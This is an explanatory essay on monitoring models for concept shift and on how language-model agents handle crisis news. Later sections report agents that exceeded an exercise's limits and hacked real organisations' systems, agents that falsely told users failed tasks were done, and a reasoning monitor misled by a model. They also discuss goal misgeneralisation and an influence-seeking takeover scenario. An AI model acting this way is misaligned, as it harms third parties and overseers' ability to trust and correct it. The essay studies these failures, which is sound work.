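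To avoid false alarms over harmless covariate shifts, WATCH gives more weight to past errors on inputs that resemble the new ones. It also runs a second betting test that uses only the inputs. If only the second test raises an alarm, the inputs have changed but the model still handles them. If only the first does, WATCH diagnoses concept shift. If both do, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct by reweighting.

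Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. It detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, respectively. A method that directly tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value took 537, 603 and 803 cases under the same limit on false alarms.

If a crisis changes both the inputs and what they mean, both of WATCH's test martingales grow, and the resulting diagnosis is extreme covariate shift, which misses the change in meaning. Most of the pandemic failures that involved concept shift were probably of this mixed kind. An operator who took the diagnosis literally would collect more data on unusual inputs without realising that the old relation no longer held for ordinary ones.

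*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) instead uses the information split I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) from the section on measuring failures. The method mixes recent cases with older ones and trains two classifiers to predict which period each case came from, one using only the input and the other using both the input and the outcome. If the second classifier predicts better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

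In the fraud wave, the first classifier can do no better than chance because the emails haven't changed. The second learns that a fraudulent request is ten times as likely to come from the crisis as from an ordinary week. Knowing the outcome adds about 0.07 bits of information per request, out of a possible 1 bit. This amount is small because most requests are genuine in both periods, but with enough requests it is clearly different from zero.

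The monitor has three possible verdicts.

- *Real*: the outcome adds information, so the relation has changed and the model needs retraining.
- *Virtual*: only the inputs have changed, so the operator can keep the model.
- *Incomparable*: the old and new inputs barely overlap, so the data can't show whether the relation has changed.

The third verdict follows from the fact that a case can reveal at most 1 bit about which of two equally likely periods it came from. If the input alone reveals 0.9 bits, the outcome can add at most 0.1, even if its relation to the input has changed completely. A small result would then mean only that there was little left to measure. Oda sets the threshold at 0.9 bits, where the best possible classifier could tell old cases from new ones at least 95% of the time. A lender whose applicants used to be 25 and are now all 60 would get this verdict. It would have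 to collect outcomes for the new applicants and start a new reference period. Meanwhile, a random sample of outcomes would still show how often the model was wrong, because counting errors doesn't require old and new inputs to overlap.

| What changed | WATCH | Oda's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, mildly | Harmless covariate shift | Virtual |
| Relation only | Concept shift | Real |
| Inputs and relation | Extreme covariate shift | Real |
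| Inputs, so much that they barely overlap | Extreme covariate shift | Incomparable |

Oda tested the monitor on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, each containing at most one kind of change. In 40 runs, it raised no false alarms, missed no shifts and identified the type correctly every time, after delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. In real insect-sensor data with five known changes, the monitor detected a change in both the inputs and the relation each time.

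Oda also rebuilt WATCH and ran it on the simulated streams. WATCH caught an abrupt change of rule much faster, within 34 to 51 cases, but it missed three of five subtler shifts and raised false alarms on two of five streams in which nothing had changed. A competitor built this version of WATCH and chose the test conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. The trade-off is plausible, though, because a monitor that updates after every case can react faster than one that waits for a large batch.

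Knowing the type of change saved work. After a simulated rule change, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After a covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points, and the monitor had correctly recommended against it.

The result depends on good classifiers, as it does with the methods for measuring past failures. If the first classifier is too simple to detect a change in the inputs, the second may detect it through the outcome, and a covariate shift will look like a concept shift. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, constructed such a case and found that a more flexible classifier removed the false signal.

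### Rehearsing a concept shift

An operator can test whether any of these alarms would work before a crisis happens by replaying real inputs with altered outcomes.

1. Take several months of logged inputs whose outcomes are known.
2. Choose a segment, such as requests from one country, and a date on which the crisis starts.
3. From that date, change some of the outcomes in the segment and leave every input as it was. To raise the fraud rate from 2% to 20%, for example, relabel a random 18.4% of the genuine requests as fraudulent.
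4. Replay the cases in their original order, and let the monitors see only the outcomes that the firm would have checked or received by then.
5. Record which alarms go off, when they do so, and how much the firm would have lost by that time.
6. Repeat this with smaller segments and weaker changes until the alarms stop working, and once with no change at all, to count the false alarms.

If changing the outcomes in a rehearsal also changes an input monitor's readings, either the monitor uses outcomes or the rehearsal accidentally changed the inputs, as happened with the forest data in the relabelling experiments.

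In the second of the two papers, Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused types of forest in a region that held 22% of the data. The input monitors did not detect the change, but the pair of classifiers did, with a result nine standard errors from zero. Pham and colleagues changed the correct labels of two kinds of clothing while leaving the photographs alone. CDSeer detected the change in every run, though more than a third of its alarms were false.

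The fourth step matters because late outcomes delay alarms. In Oda's tests, holding outcomes back by 1,000 cases delayed detection by exactly 1,000 cases. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm that worked with immediate outcomes never went off during the test when outcomes arrived a month late.

A rehearsal tests only the changes that somebody thought of. The checks also continue as usual in a rehearsal, but in a real emergency the people who make the telephone calls may be ill or busy. An operator can simulate this by deleting half of the checks. A crisis that also changes the inputs is harder to rehearse, because the operator has to invent realistic new ones.

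The most serious gap in these rehearsals is that they don't cover changed consequences. Relabelling a request changes whether the prediction was right, but not what happens to a supplier whose payment the firm holds. Relabelling frauds can't reproduce the credit crunch example, where only the harm from a delay changed, so a system that passed every rehearsal could still put the firm's suppliers out of business.

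To detect such a change, the firm has to record a different outcome. It could call a random sample of the genuine suppliers whose payments it held and ask how the delay had affected them. If it counted how many had missed a payroll, it could calculate the sample size and rehearse a rise in that number as it did for fraud.

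## Judging language-model agents

Every system discussed so far received a fixed set of inputs, and someone had to decide in advance which conditions to include. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. Its inputs are less restricted because they include whatever those tools return. If the firm in the payment example replaced its classifier with an agent, the agent could read an FBI warning about supplier fraud on the day it came out.

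The best reason to expect agents to cope better with a crisis is that they can read about it, which would turn the hidden variable into a text input. Unlike an ordinary model given a new "pandemic" variable, a language model has been trained on text about many past epidemics, bank runs and frauds, so it may interpret a fraud warning correctly even if the firm's own records contain no fraud wave. An agent could also have read Meta's new guidance on violent speech.

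For this to help, the news has to reach the agent's *context*, the text the model reads when it acts. The agent then has to believe the news, meaning that it treats the news as true in its reasoning and answers. Finally, it has to act differently. If these steps had chances of 90%, 80% and 50%, each given that the previous steps happened, the agent would respond to the crisis 36% of the time.

### Does the news reach the agent?

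On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, about the capture, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity was also wrong, but Claude and Gemini were not, as Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

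ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, but that can't fully explain its first answer, because it searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days later. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) concludes that the fault lay in deciding when to search. Searching takes time and money, so these services search only when an automatic process classifies a question as needing it. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. The system may therefore have checked the news less thoroughly because it was strange. The evidence from ChatGPT is weak, though, because it comes from one repeated question, and much more coverage was available the second time.

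Newer models rely on search much more than older ones. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) put 90 shopping questions to seven OpenAI releases, with web search available but optional, and used another model to judge how much of each answer came from memory. The share fell from about half for GPT-4.1 to 14% for GPT-5.6. But shopping questions give a model an obvious reason to search. A payment agent that receives a supplier's request for new bank details has no such prompt to check the news.

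An agent may also search only for what it already suspects. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning, not from anything it had found. After the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Fruitless searching had led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

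A firm can avoid much of this by putting official warnings and rule changes into the agent's context instead of waiting for the agent to search for them.

### Does the agent believe it?

In November 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that it was still that year. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots of search results, it accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date once it could go online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another case, in which the model treated a writer's newsletter about recent AI news as fiction set in an imagined future.

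Some doubt is reasonable, because an agent that believed every alarming message would be easy to fool. The agent is at fault if it dismisses each new report as though it were the first. Suppose it starts by giving an emergency a 0.1% chance, and that a news article would certainly appear if the emergency were real and would appear 1% of the time if it were not. After one article, the agent should put the chance at only 9%. After two independent articles it should be 91%, and after three, 99.9%.

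Models are more likely to disbelieve crisis news because it is unusual. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when a text contradicted what models had learned in training, they were more likely to follow their training if the text was less plausible. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content alone and labelled a genuine construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable".

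Models do much better with ordinary updates. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions correctly. With its own web search, it was right on 94% of the questions it didn't decline to answer.

The remaining errors depended on how closely the models read. In a test where seven model configurations received the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when a model had read only the short extracts on the results page, and 1.3% of the time when it had opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Harder questions might explain some of this difference, but when Walters and colleagues put the right page directly into the prompt,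 one model's endorsements of outdated sports claims fell from 14 in 50 to none. Another's only halved, from 16 in 49 to 8. Measurements inside the second model showed that the page had strengthened the new answer, but in the failed cases it hadn't weakened the old one enough.

A model can also prefer an outdated answer when it has already learned the newer fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small models on changes of office-holder. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one. Adding a date to the question corrected 61% to 81% of these errors. Stating today's date in the prompt is therefore an easy precaution, but a model may not accept the date, as happened with Gemini 3.

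### Does the agent act differently?

The clearest evidence on how agents act comes from tests of small software changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar, a task list and a mail service. After an agent completed one task successfully, the service changed one detail without notice, and the agent received a second task of the same kind. For example, priority 1 might have meant "highest" in the first task and "lowest" in the second. The service accepted either number and returned the same confirmation, so at the level of a single command this is almost pure concept shift.

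The table gives the share of second tasks that agents completed correctly. The middle column covers cases where a number's meaning changed and the documentation listed the allowed numbers but didn't explain them.

| The agent's earlier experience | Documentation doesn't explain the numbers | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
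| With the version before the change | 23% | 26–49% |

In the middle column, an experienced agent could not have known about the change before it acted, so its first attempt was bound to fail. It could have checked the stored task afterwards and corrected it, but most agents didn't. The right-hand column is more worrying because the agents could have looked up the answer. In some of those runs, the tool's description, which was already in the context, listed the new field name, yet agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 49% of the time. They copied their earlier command. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done.

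Xu and colleagues also tried telling the agents about the update, which barely helped. This weakens the optimistic argument, because these agents had been given the hidden variable in words. Telling agents to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Having agents check the result after each action, a small form of outcome monitoring, did work, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Several of the six models were fast, cheap versions, so stronger models might do better.

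Capability mattered in Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026). Agents chose among four actions in simulated settings such as finance and healthcare, and a hidden rule determined which action was best. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One relevant input stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third reversed its effect, but the agents saw the same input fields as before. *GLOVE* (2026) calls this kind of change "implicit" drift and gives the example of a shopping task in which "warm color" changes from meaning yellow to meaning red.

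The agents in Wang and colleagues' test received feedback on their choices and could run experiments, so they had the information that an input monitor lacks. Their descriptions of what had changed were scored on a scale that penalised both missed and invented changes. Scores ranged from 6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 64% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, with GPT-6 Sol at 48%. The test was harder than many real jobs, because it removed completed cases from the agent's context. Leaving them in raised overall performance by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

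Agents can also read something useful and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On everyday office tasks, they saw it in over 90% of runs and used it in fewer than 7%. This is only an analogy for crisis news, because an agent might reasonably avoid a file labelled as the solution if using it looks like cheating, whereas a payment agent has no such reason to ignore a fraud warning.

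### A simulation that was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases where agents misjudged their situation and affected real organisations. Claude models were taking security tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

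The task looked like a familiar exercise, and the same actions would have harmed nobody in a simulation. Only their consequences had changed, but unlike in the credit crunch example, the inputs contained plenty of evidence of this.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised that the evidence came from real systems in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model never considered the question in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72%, it described the evidence as part of the simulation. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but what it had already read and done seems to have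 kept it from doing so.

Models that recognised their targets might be real did not always stop. When Anthropic replayed one decision with clearer signs that the systems were real, the share of replies acknowledging that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went beyond the limits of the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that the systems were real. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. A third model stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real, but in most replays it carried on.

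The position of a warning also mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three more steps of the model's own work followed it. Together with the results on software changes, this suggests a firm should attach a fraud warning to every request it affects. A warning at the start of a long session may have little effect by the end.

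These security tests lacked the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the scenario, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Goals that separate in a crisis

Even an agent that understands a crisis may respond badly if it has learned the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains skilled in a new situation but pursues a stand-in for the goal its designers intended. The classic example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained agents to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles expertly but ran past the coin to the end of the level.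 "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour the intended goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a situation *distinguishing* if pursuing a stand-in for the true goal would do much worse than pursuing the true goal itself. The danger is greatest when such situations are very rare in training and very common in deployment.

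Suppose the firm wants its payment agent to pay genuine suppliers, who sign their requests electronically. During training, almost every correctly signed request is genuine, so the agent may learn to approve any request that is correctly signed. Then, in a crisis, criminals gain control of suppliers' accounts and can sign requests, while some honest suppliers shut down.

| Requests per week | Ordinary week | Crisis week |
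|---|---|---|
| Genuine and correctly signed | 490 | 400 |
| Fraudulent but correctly signed | 1 | 90 |
| Fraudulent and badly signed | 9 | 10 |
| All correctly signed requests | 491 | 490 |

The two goals call for different decisions on one request in an ordinary week and on 90 in the crisis week. If the fraudulent requests read like genuine ones, no input is unusual. Both weeks have the same total number of requests, and the number of correctly signed requests differs by only one. In the crisis week, an agent pursuing the stand-in goal would pay 90 fraudulent requests and make no mistakes by the standard of that goal.

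The 90 payments alone don't show that the agent has the wrong goal, because an ordinary classifier would make them too. The agent could have the right goal and not know about the stolen accounts. To find out, the firm could tell it that criminals can now produce valid signatures. If the agent wants to pay genuine suppliers, it should start calling them to check requests. If it has learned to approve valid signatures instead, it would understand the warning and still approve the requests, and might also help a caller replace a lost signing key.

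Testing the agent on past requests would probably not reveal the second problem. With one distinguishing request in 500, the firm would need to test about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would do better to write distinguishing cases itself, including some with a valid signature but clear evidence of fraud.

The experimental evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes mainly from simple games, and it is unclear how often the problem affects current agents. The Anthropic incidents resemble it in one respect. The goals "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming anyone" would have required the same actions in a sealed simulation, but the models were online, where the two goals required different actions. However, Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their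 assigned tasks.

### When many agents fail together

Suppose 1,000 firms use payment agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms will suffer losses, and banks and insurers can probably cope. If all the agents are copies of one model and fail for the same reason, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 will fail in the same week. The average number of failures is 100 in both cases, but 1,000 failures in one week could cause another crisis.

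The best-known account of such a failure is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the second half, Christiano argues that training may produce systems that seek influence. These systems would do well in training because doing so gains them influence, and at first they would mostly be useful. As society automated more of its work, it would eventually be unable to recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well.

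Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock makes a few systems fail, and their failures make the shock larger, pushing more systems into conditions unlike their training. This could happen without any system seeking influence, and Christiano notes that human failures would probably make it worse.

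*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) supports the more modest part of this argument with a simulation. It placed trading agents in an artificial stock market and introduced a large sale that normally lowered prices by 2.6%. With 200 agents running on a DeepSeek model, the sale became a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents, in 94%. The agents saw prices falling and sold. One agent selling would hardly affect the market, but several hundred selling together caused the crash. Agents based on another model held their shares after some news that made the DeepSeek agents sell, so a mix of models might reduce the risk. Hard trading limits combined with a second safeguard prevented the crashes.

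The claim about influence-seeking is more speculative, and readers raised several objections in the comments on Christiano's essay. Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so reason to police one another. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which would be disastrous but is unlikely without strong coordination. Wei Dai replied that such systems might come to see a catastrophe as a faster or surer way to gain influence, and added that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination.

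Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make these problems worse, since companies and other organisations also seek influence and society usually keeps them in check. Ngo later called the scenario very vague, because it doesn't say what the failing systems do or which failures people couldn't recover from, and gave it a lower probability. Christiano didn't present it as the most likely future, and expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

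In both Christiano's scenario and the ordinary payment agent's case, an agent that reads the news may recognise a crisis that its external monitor misses, if the monitor tracks only emails and approvals. The firm could benefit from this by asking the agent to report any news that affects its decisions. But an agent with the wrong goal could use what it knows to choose when to change its behaviour, and the monitor would give the firm no warning.

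Giving the monitor access to the agent's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is sound. Anthropic found that such a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the systems were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour. For the payment agent, the equivalent is a rule that holds a sample of payments until someone has called the supplier, whatever the agent reports.
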